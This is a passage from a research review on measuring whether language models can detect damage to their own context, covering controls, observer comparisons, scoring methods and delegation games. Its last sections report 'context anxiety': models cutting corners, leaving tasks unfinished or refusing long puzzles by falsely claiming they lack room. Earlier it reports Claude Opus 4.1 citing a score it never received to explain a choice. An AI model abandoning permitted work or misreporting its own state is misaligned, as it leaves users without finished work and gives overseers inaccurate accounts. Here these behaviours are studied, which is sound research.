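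Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used this kind of averaging to cancel out a preference for the first or second option. They also worded their questions in eight different ways, because a result that appears with only one wording may be weak evidence about the model. Li and colleagues used only "Say something" as the user's message before every sentence, so that it could not reveal what the labels meant. When models had to imitate a label, the researchers also swapped the labels 0 and 1 between groups of sentences, in case the models responded to the numbers themselves.

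Even a neutrally worded question about the state of a model's context is a cue, because users rarely ask one without a reason. A prompt that describes an experiment on damaged memory reveals that reason. Sham trials control for these cues by using exactly the same prompt, question and software as the other trials but leaving the cache intact. Signs of a test may still make the model report damage more often overall, but they can't help it tell a damaged context from a sham.

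Aoki and colleagues show how misleading a result can be without such a baseline. They told models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score that followed each repetition. A classifier produced the score by estimating from the hidden states how positive the sentence was. The hidden states became more positive over the turns, and so did the models' own descriptions of the sentence. This happened whether the researchers gave higher scores to more positive states, gave them to more negative states, or gave out scores at random. If they had tested only the first condition, the change would have looked like control over an internal state.

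Differences between the conditions were small and inconsistent across the four models and three datasets. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) held the sentence constant in a similar way and found small but significant activation control in three of ten models. When models could write freely, pattern matching explained at least part of the apparent activation control. A strict experimental control can therefore greatly shrink an effect without removing it in every model.

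### Unfamiliar damage

A model can learn from its training data that people lose track of long documents, and from a few examples in the prompt which contexts an experimenter counts as damaged. Neither should help it much in recognizing damage that looks different or doesn't show in the text. The experimenter can therefore let the model practise on one kind of damage, such as contradictory text, and test it on another, such as missing cache entries.

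Research on whether models know what they know uses the same logic. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may learn which features of a question usually go with a wrong answer. These features are unlikely to be the same in a very different set of questions, so a model that still predicts its accuracy there is probably using something else. They cite several studies that found some evidence of this, though the set-ups differ a lot.

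A model could pass many transfer tests by reporting any irregularity as damage, much as a fixed value for declining a test carried over to new tasks in the animal research. The new trials should therefore include harmless oddities, like the second look at the raisins that Templer gave the monkeys. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a model could have an internal signal for one kind of damage and none for another.

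### Comparing the model with an outside observer

Experimenters can't list every cue in a long text in advance, but they can compare the model with a text-only observer, which sees the same text and guesses whether the model is impaired. The observer can use any visible cue, including ones the experimenters overlooked. If its guesses are as accurate as the model's reports, the reports provide no evidence that the model has privileged access to its own state.

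Researchers disagree about how strong the observer should be. Song, Lederman and colleagues require a model's self-report to be more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses no more computation. Singh and colleagues define the requirement using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *t* is the text, *h*(*t*) the hidden states and *y* the condition to report, then *I*(*t*; *y*) should be low and *I*(*h*(*t*); *y*) should be high.

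Taken literally, an unaltered model can't meet this second requirement. Its hidden states follow from the text and its fixed parameters, so anyone with both could recompute them. The hidden states therefore can't contain more information about *y* than the text does:

$$I(h(t);y)\le I(t;y)$$

In practice, the requirement has to mean that an observer can't extract the information with reasonable effort, which is why the limit on effort matters. Damaging the KV cache avoids this problem because the hidden states then depend on the damage as well as the text. If the experimenter chooses at random which caches to damage, the text contains no information about that choice.

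The choice of comparison model can create a false impression of privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu note that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two are different. They examined 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. For pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", they measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability and also asked the model which was better English. They checked how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of the other models.

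The answers contained information, since they matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. Even within a single model, the correlation was never above 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result. The models were good at both tasks, so they had probably understood the questions.

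Comparing a model with an observer can also hide privileged access that the model does have. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used another model's hidden states for the same question generally did about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so each model's difficulties were a good guide to the other's. On questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones. The study tested what information the hidden states contain, not whether the models could report it. For tests of self-report, it suggests paying most attention to cases where the observer would succeed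 and the model fails.

Binder and colleagues provide the best-known case of a model predicting its own behaviour better than an outside observer can. They trained models to predict features of their own replies, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your output?" They then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the result can't be due to one of them being more capable. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

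Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Song, Mahowald and Hu reply that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. A model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did. Before the training, models predicted their own behavior little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. After it, they still failed to predict features of their long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged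 (76.5% to 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models internally simulate the start of their reply and then read off the feature they were asked about. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give privileged access, though not introspection in their strong sense. It could still be enough for reporting degradation. A model asked whether it can still find a password might begin to retrieve it and get a weak result, and damage to the cache would change that result. This would be monitoring, although Binder and colleagues did not test it on damaged contexts.

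The fairest observer for such a test is an intact copy of the same model. It has the same text and the same parameters, including any information they hold about how models fail, and differs only in having a full cache. The experimenter can prompt it to predict whether a copy that has the same text but may be missing cache entries will answer correctly. If the damaged model reports its failures more accurately than the intact copy predicts them, neither a difference in ability nor a visible cue can explain the advantage.

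## How to elicit a report and score it

After damaging some contexts, leaving others intact and setting up an observer for comparison, an experimenter must decide what kind of report to ask the model for. A monkey can report only through its actions, but a language model can also describe its condition in words or rate it with a number. The same model can do well with one kind of report and badly with another, and some scoring methods make a useless report look informative.

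### Words, numbers and choices

A free-text report such as "I can no longer find the earlier instructions" can name the missing content, which the experimenter can then check against the deleted cache entries. But a fluent description may only echo human writing about confusion. Free text is also hard to score, because someone has to decide whether "this is a lot to keep track of" counts as a report of damage.

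Numerical confidence is easier to score and can reveal differences that a yes-or-no answer hides, as it did for one of the models whose activations Ferrara altered. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is a separate quality, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one, and who therefore has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration.

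An experimenter can also calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with the confidence stated by four models and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

The animal experiments suggest a third approach, which is to give the model a choice with consequences. The table compares the main options.

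| Form of report | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | Which content is missing | Whether the words are only a learned phrase |
| Numerical confidence | Small differences between trials | Whether the model would act on the number |
| Declining to answer | Whether the model avoids questions it would get wrong | Whether it would have got a declined question right |
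| Delegating to a teammate | Whether the model weighs its own chances against someone else's | Whether it rarely delegates because it is confident or because it is reluctant |
| Wagering on an answer | An answer and a judgement on every trial | Whether the model has only reread its answer and spotted a mistake |
| Asking to see the material again | Whether the model looks for the information it lacks | Whether it asks out of habit |

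The last option suits context degradation because seeing the material again can repair the fault. An experimenter could delete the cache entries for one of two passages and offer to show the model either passage again. A model that monitors its context should choose the passage whose entries were deleted, while a habit of rereading long documents would not favour either.

A model's choice depends on its threshold for acting as well as on any internal signal. When Kumaran and colleagues let models decline difficult questions, the four models they analysed declined between 27% and 82% of them. A fifth declined only 4%, too few to analyse. The rewards also usually exist only as a sentence in the prompt, unlike the raisins given to monkeys in animal studies.

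### Games adapted from animal experiments

*Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke, 2025) tested reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, and vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on an established animal task. Each system had to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity across trials. It received a reward for a correct choice and a punishment for a wrong one, and it could also decline to choose. The study measured whether the systems declined more often when the stimuli were more alike, and found "some limited evidence" that they monitored their own uncertainty. But the task has the same weakness as the dolphin's tone task, since a system could learn to decline on similar pairs without monitoring its uncertainty.

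Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed two games that also avoid asking models about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. If the model has a probability *p* of being right and the teammate has a probability *t*, the model should answer when

$$p > t$$

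This is the monkey's decision about declining a test, with the teammate's chance of success in place of the small sure reward. The experiment went as follows:

1. The model answered every question by itself, which gave a baseline.
2. In a new prompt, it saw a record of 50 other questions. The record showed its own answers, usually without marking them, and whether the teammate had been right.
3. For each new question, it answered or delegated.
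4. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's baseline results on the same questions.

The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, which has short factual ones. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to vary subject and format separately. The 17 models came from six companies and included GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. All date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

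A model could do well at this game by delegating questions that look difficult. Ackerman therefore calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what the questions' visible features can predict. These included topic, length, proportion of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, a human difficulty rating. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of the percentage of college-educated people who would know the answer.

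Many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right at baseline and delegate the others, but the effect was small. The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, so baseline success explained at most about 9% of the variation that the visible features did not explain. The effect was generally stronger in newer models, but few models showed it on all four sets.

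Baseline success is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman used the entropy of the baseline answer instead:

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly across the options. With four options, it is about 0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and 1.39 if all four are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. A model has no access to its own token probabilities, because the software computes them after the last layer, but an earlier internal signal may vary with them and influence the decision.

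Several things may have kept the correlations low. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Models also gave different answers in the baseline and the game to nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. Visible cues often influenced the decision as much as confidence did, and were not always good ones. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

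Ackerman's results also show how a model's stated explanation can mislead. When the prompt didn't restrict Claude Opus 4.1 to a single letter, it sometimes explained its decision to answer or delegate by citing its score on the first 50 questions, though it had received no such score. It cited 22% when it then delegated, and 64% in two cases where it then answered.

The game presented the options to answer and to delegate together, so response competition could have affected the model's choices. Ackerman checked this with a version in which the model chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it chose to. The effect shrank but generally remained. Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. Compared with decisions in the game, these ratings mostly followed the visible cues more closely and the models' entropy less closely. Decisions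 in a simpler game, in which the model could pass for no points, also depended more on how hard the question looked than decisions in the first game did. Choices can therefore depend less on surface cues than stated confidence does, but this depends on how the choice is set up.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question from the baseline again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong (which may be untrue), and has to give a different one. The prompt does not show the earlier answer. A model that can work out what it would have said can avoid repeating it.

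Answers also change simply because the prompt is different. As a control, Ackerman told the models that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. If *m* is the share of answers that change when the model hears it was wrong, and *m*₀ is the share that change after the neutral message, the score is

$$\text{lift}=\frac{m-m_0}{1-m_0}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after the other message scores 0.375. A score of 1 means the model always avoided its earlier answer. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

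A model might also change its answer by picking at random, choosing something implausible, or making its choice noisier. Ackerman tested these explanations on the multiple-choice questions, using only models whose answer probabilities were available. Random picking did not fit, because models did better than chance on questions they had really got wrong at baseline. Most models also tended to switch to the option they had ranked second at baseline. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same games, GPT-4o did this in 73.1% of its changed answers on factual questions and 43.5% on GPQA, compared with the roughly 33% expected from picking randomly among the other three options.

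Extra noise was harder to rule out, because several models had higher entropy in the game than at baseline. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets. Even these models were most likely to change an answer when they had been uncertain about it. That is odd for a system that can foresee its answers, since an answer should be easiest to foresee, and so to avoid, when the model is sure of it.

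### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested more directly whether confidence controls a model's choices. They had models answer 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the models' confidence, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence in the first run predicted which questions it declined in the second.

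The researchers then added a vector to the hidden states of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest, so an internal signal clearly affected whether it answered. But the signal was not a good guide to which answers were right, because accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the model went from answering about a third of the questions to nearly all of them.

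Kumaran and colleagues also told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it had 80% confidence in an answer and the threshold was 46%, it still declined about half the time. An experimenter therefore can't infer a model's confidence from how often it declines.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to conflict with this. Nine models rated their chance of success before solving a problem and their confidence in the answer afterwards. Both ratings tended to be higher when the answer was right, but the models' reasoning was not consistently longer or shorter when their confidence was low.

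The difference may come from what the models were told to do. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models an explicit option to decline, while Cao and colleagues didn't tell theirs to adjust their effort. Similarly, a model could have a signal that its context is damaged but carry on regardless unless the prompt gives it a way to respond.

Cao and colleagues then built a program that used the ratings to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try again. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Some of this gain came from making more attempts, since combining four attempts at every problem gave 53.7%. However, that cost nearly twice as much. The ratings were useful, but they did not reliably identify the best of several attempts at the same problem. This suggests that they mostly distinguish hard problems from easy ones, which an outside observer might also be able to do.

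### Predicting later memory

A user might want to know whether a model will still be able to use a document after another 100,000 tokens. To study the same question in people, psychologists use judgements of learning, in which someone predicts how well they will later remember what they have just studied.

*Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compared how well people and GPT models predict human memory. In the experiment, 78 people read pairs of sentences, rated how memorable the second sentence was, and later tried to recognise it. Three GPT models rated the same sentences. People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, but Huff and Ulakci found no significant relation between the models' ratings and what those people recognised. The experiment did not test what the models themselves could retrieve,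 so it does not show, as Liu and colleagues say it does, that GPT models largely fail to predict their own future memory performance.

The models were therefore predicting someone else's memory, which people also do poorly. *Predicting others' memory performance* (2017) attributes this to people not having access to how another person processed the material. Huff and Ulakci acknowledge that human judgements refer to the person's own memory while the models' ratings do not.

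A proper test would ask a model to predict which facts it will be able to retrieve. The test would then lengthen or compact the model's context and ask for those facts. The timing of the prediction would matter. According to *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, people predict their later memory more accurately after a delay than straight after studying. A model that predicts straight after reading still has the whole document in its context, so it has no loss to detect yet.

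*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing models' judgements of their own memory. Models had to remember whether they had completed a word pair themselves or received it from the experimenter, and rate their confidence. For pairs from the experimenter, confidence was usually higher when the model was right. For pairs the models had completed, most models made too few errors for the researchers to compare confidence in wrong and right answers, so they could not calculate a score. The same can happen when the context is intact, so an experimenter needs questions hard enough to produce some errors even then.

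### Scoring reports of damage

Suppose a model with a damaged context answers 71 of 100 questions correctly and reports damage on all 100. If it never reports damage when its context is intact, it detects damage perfectly. But since it gives the same report for right and wrong answers, the reports don't help identify the 29 wrong ones. Detecting damage and judging individual answers therefore need separate scores.

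For detecting damage, the hit rate *H* is the share of damaged trials on which the model reports damage, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sham trials on which it does so. The standard measure of discrimination is

$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16. A *d′* of 0 means the reports do not distinguish damaged trials from intact ones.

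The table compares two models and a text-only observer. The percentages assume equal numbers of damaged and sham trials.

| | *H* | *F* | Reports that are right | *d′* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Text-only observer | 0.68 | 0.58 | 55% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 67.5% | 1.16 | 0.79 |

For model A, *z*(0.70) is 0.524 and *z*(0.60) is 0.253, so *d′* is 0.27. Model A catches 70% of the damage, but only because it reports damage most of the time, whether or not there is any. The observer does about equally well from the text alone, so model A's reports add almost no information. Model B misses more than half of the damage, but its reports are much more informative because it rarely reports damage when there is none. Its *d′* is −0.126 − (−1.282), or 1.16. This counts as evidence of monitoring only if it is higher than an observer's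 score on model B's own trials.

Signal detection theory, the source of *d′*, measures the tendency to report damage separately, with the criterion

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The criterion is −0.39 for model A, which leans towards reporting damage, and 0.70 for model B, which leans against it. A prompt can change the criterion a lot. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5 several two-choice tasks and told it that one of the answers was risky. The criterion was below −0.6 when one answer was the risky one and above 0.6 when the other was. *d′* mostly stayed the same, as it ideally would, but it changed clearly in 4 of 27 comparisons across three models. Experimenters should therefore compare *d′* under the same prompt where possible.

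AUROC uses graded reports, such as confidence figures or the probability of the word "yes". Here it is the chance that a damaged trial gets a stronger report than an intact one, with ties counting as half. The figures in the table assume that the internal signal follows a normal curve with the same spread in both conditions. In that case

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of *z*. With real graded reports, the experimenter can calculate AUROC directly and doesn't need this assumption.

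In a small sample, a model may have no false alarms at all, say in 50 sham trials, and its *d′* would then be infinite because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of trials, which makes *F* about 0.01 in this example.

### Scoring confidence in individual answers

AUROC can also measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than damaged trials from intact ones. This version depends on how well the model does the task, which makes it misleading when a context is damaged.

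Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers and judges its own evidence perfectly. If its *d′* on the task is 2, it gets about 84% of the answers right and its confidence has an AUROC of about 0.80. If damage reduces its *d′* to 1, its accuracy falls to 69% and its AUROC to about 0.66. The AUROC falls because the model has less evidence, though it still uses all of it, so the drop doesn't show that the damage impaired the model's self-monitoring.

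Psychologists deal with this problem by calculating meta-*d′*, the task *d′* that a perfect judge of its own evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. They then divide it by the actual *d′*:

$$M_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers, and 0 means they use none. The model in the example has a ratio of 1 both before and after the damage. If its ratio had fallen to 0.5, both its answers and its judgement of them would have deteriorated.

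Servajean and Servajean calculated this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5 and DeepSeek used their evidence about equally well on all three tasks, but their AUROC varied with their performance. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, Mistral's confidence on the speech task had a lower AUROC than DeepSeek's on the sentiment task but a higher ratio.

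Meta-*d′* works best for questions with two possible answers. An experimenter can recode open-ended answers as right or wrong, but this may violate the measure's assumptions. Meta-*d′* also requires many trials. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 for each model and task, which would be expensive with long contexts. Recent work suggests that the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* is not completely independent of task performance.

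### Whether reports add to visible cues

Model A and its observer have nearly the same *d′*, but they could be right on different trials. If so, someone who had both would do better than with either alone. A regression can test this by predicting each error from the report and the visible cues together:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})}=\beta_0+\beta_L L+\beta_T T+\beta_O O+\beta_R R$$

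*L* is the length of the context, *T* is the number of turns, *O* is the observer's estimate that the model will fail, and *R* is the model's report. The experimenter fits the regression with and without *R* and checks whether including it improves predictions on new trials. Suppose *R* is 1 when the model reports damage and 0 otherwise, and *β*_R is 0.7. Since *e*^0.7 is about 2, a report of damage roughly doubles the odds of an error, which would raise a 20% chance of error to 33%.

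Kumaran and colleagues used regressions like this to predict when models would decline to answer. For GPT-4o, confidence was a much better predictor than the question's difficulty, and difficulty added little once confidence was in the regression. In all four models, stated confidence improved the predictions even when the regression already included confidence from token probabilities, although stated confidence was the worse of the two at separating right answers from wrong ones. A test of whether reports are accurate therefore has to measure how well they predict the model's errors, not just its choices.

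The result depends on how well the regression represents the cues. If *O* is only yes or no, the report may seem to add information just because it is more finely graded, so the observer should give a probability. Length may also have a nonlinear effect, such as a sudden drop in accuracy beyond 100,000 tokens. Trials from the same conversation are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the results look more certain than they are.

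Even a report that passes this test may reflect the model's usual weakness on a certain kind of question, which the observer might not know about, rather than the state of the context. The experimenter can control for this by adding the model's clean-context accuracy on the same question to the regression. If the report still predicts errors, it is more likely to reflect what has happened to the context.

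### What a null result can show

If reports do no better than the observer, the model may have no useful internal signal, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. A result that is not statistically significant is consistent with either explanation. In Huff and Ulakci's study, the slope relating people's ratings to their later memory was 0.167 when the two sentences were on the same topic. For GPT-4o, it was 0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.159 to 0.248. That interval includes both zero and the human figure, so GPT-4o's ratings might have been useless or as good as people's.

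An equivalence test instead checks whether the result is close enough to zero to ignore. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, the difference is negligible. If it lies entirely outside, the difference matters, and if it crosses the edge, the result is inconclusive. Servajean and Servajean had so many trials that even trivial differences could be statistically significant. They used this three-way rule with a margin of 0.1 on either side of zero for *d′*, and with a Bayesian version of the interval for some measures.

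The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of trials. With *n* damaged and *n* sham trials, the variance of *d′* is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(d')\approx\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{H(1-H)}{\varphi(z(H))^2}+\frac{F(1-F)}{\varphi(z(F))^2}\right]$$

where *φ* is the height of the normal curve. The difference in *d′* between model A and its observer is about 0.005. With 100 trials of each kind, its 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.51, so the model could still be much better or much worse than the observer. With 3,000 of each, the interval runs from −0.09 to just under 0.10 and fits inside the margin of 0.1. These figures assume that the model and the observer make their errors independently. If they tend to be wrong on the same trials, the intervals will be narrower.

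A wider margin of 0.3 would need only about 300 trials of each kind. The experimenter must choose the margin before seeing the results, because any difference looks negligible if the margin is wide enough.

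## What models say about their remaining context

People who use coding agents rarely ask for a confidence rating, but they do see unprompted remarks about running out of context. These are the self-reports users see most often, though they concern how full the context window is, not how impaired the model is. Developers have found several ways to make them appear or disappear.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near its limit

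In 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, studied this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nolan (2025) reports in *'I think you're testing me'* that Cognition found the model summarising its work, making quicker decisions and writing more notes for itself as it approached its context limit. That is sensible for an agent about to lose its history, but the model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished while it still had plenty of space. Cognition called this context anxiety.

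The model also underestimated how many tokens it had left, and Cognition remarked that it was "very precise about these wrong estimates". A language model can write an exact figure, such as "23,400 tokens", as easily as a vague one, so a precise estimate doesn't show that the model measured its remaining context.

Cognition solved the problem by switching on a trial version of the model with a 1-million-token window and capping the agent's use at 200,000 tokens, after which the model behaved normally.

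This works as an informal experiment because it separates the length of the context from the space that seems to remain. A session of 180,000 tokens fills 90% of the ordinary window and 18% of the larger one. The text can be the same in both, so any damage from length should be about the same. If that damage had caused the shortcuts, they should have continued in the larger window. They stopped, so they probably depended on how much space the model appeared to have.

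The comparison leaves a lot uncontrolled. Nolan doesn't report how often the model cut corners under either setting, or mention any sessions that Cognition reran with only the window changed. Anthropic may also have run the model differently in other ways when it used the larger window. And a return to normal behaviour doesn't show that the model was working well at 180,000 tokens. If its accuracy had fallen by then, the larger window would have removed a sign of the problem without fixing it.

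### How a model learns its budget

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* described Sonnet 4.5 as having "built-in context awareness", but the tokens are counted outside the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company's software writes the window size, such as 200,000 tokens, into the system prompt of every request. After each tool call, it adds a line with the number of tokens used and remaining, such as 35,000 and 165,000, which the model can copy.

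An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation gives the stated total as 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million tokens, depending on the customer's context window. Cognition's workaround therefore very likely changed a number in the text the model read. If so, that surface cue is enough to explain the whole effect.

Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its remaining context were too low, and it seems to have been adding a guess of its own rather than only copying the last figure it was given. The model keeps writing between updates, so that figure is slightly too high. Copying it would produce an overestimate, unless the software had deleted some of the conversation in the meantime.

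It may have learned to hurry during training. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* introduces the feature by noting that agents increasingly reached the context window limit during training. A model whose attempts often ended that way could learn to finish early whenever the stated number is low, without detecting anything about its own condition. Anthropic wanted the opposite, and the earlier documentation describes training Claude to keep working until the very end.

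### What current models receive

Most current Claude models receive no automatic count of their remaining context. Anthropic's documentation lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as receiving one, although an earlier version also listed Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company had retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms by December 2026.

Developers can still give most newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, a countdown by setting a task budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this as an advisory allowance for everything the model does in response to one user message, including reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the reply. The countdown therefore tracks the tokens used on a task, not how full the context window is.

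The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns of an error that amounts to an accidental test with a false count. Suppose an agent has spent 30,000 of its 100,000 tokens. If the developer's program sends a remaining budget of 70,000 but also resends the whole conversation, Anthropic's software subtracts the same 30,000 again and shows the model 40,000. Claude then wraps up earlier than it needs to, although only the number is wrong and the context is no more degraded than before. The same page warns that Claude may refuse a task, or shrink it, if the stated budget is clearly too small. Anthropic publishes no measurements of either effect.

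The behaviour has become rarer, but in very long sessions Claude Fable 5 still occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that a visible countdown is the most common trigger. It advises developers to hide the countdown or add a sentence telling the model it has plenty of context. For the next model, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still recommends a prompt that includes an instruction against stopping because the session is long.

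If one reassuring sentence can stop the behaviour, the model is probably responding to text, though the sentence could instead be overriding a real internal signal. A countdown doesn't explain every case, but the length of the session could be the cue in the others.

Anthropic's engineers also found, while building a system for long coding jobs, that compaction was not enough to prevent context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5, even though it frees most of the window. They had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover. The model may have reacted to the summary, which describes a long session, or it may have filled the window again. Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing the behaviour, and the engineers dropped the resets. They credit the newer model, but Anthropic's documentation does not list Opus 4.5 among the models that receive a count of their remaining context, so the lack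 of a count might explain the change equally well.

### The MIT study

Igbinedion and colleagues, a group at MIT, tested context anxiety systematically in a paper for the 2026 ICML conference. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

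$$2^n-1$$

moves, which is 3 for two disks and 4,095 for twelve. The models had to write every move on its own line. The prompt gave the rules and the number of disks but mentioned no token limit.

The researchers wrote 30 problems for each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks excluding 9 and 11, and varied the peg names to make memorised solutions less useful. They gave the problems to six models from 2025 and obtained 1,585 usable attempts.

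A judge model then read the reasoning behind each attempt and looked for statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. Remarks that the puzzle was difficult did not count. The main results come from a single judge. As a check, the researchers also had the six models they were testing act as judges, and pairs of these judges agreed 77.9% of the time.

Three people also labelled 50 of the attempts. Compared with their consensus, the panel wrongly flagged 21.2% of the attempts without context anxiety and missed 20.0% of those with it. The people didn't agree very well with each other either, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

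The researchers called a failure anxiety-driven if the model gave up while claiming it lacked room, and capability-driven if it tried and got the answer wrong. The table gives the share of each model's failures that were anxiety-driven, along with the model's output limit and its accuracy on the three largest puzzles.

| Model | Failures that were anxiety-driven | Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy, 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks |
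|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 22% | 3% | 0% |

Statements about length became more common as the number of disks rose, and Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 refused nearly all of the hardest problems. Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted Cognition's complaint, rarely gave up this way. The puzzle needs only one reply and no tool calls, so the model never received an updated count of its remaining context. The term "context anxiety" may cover two behaviours, one caused by shrinking context and the other by the prospect of a long answer.

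Giving up also lowered scores less than one would expect from the first column, because many of the abandoned attempts would probably have failed anyway. Gemini almost never gave up, yet it solved fewer of the ten-disk problems than Sonnet 3.7.

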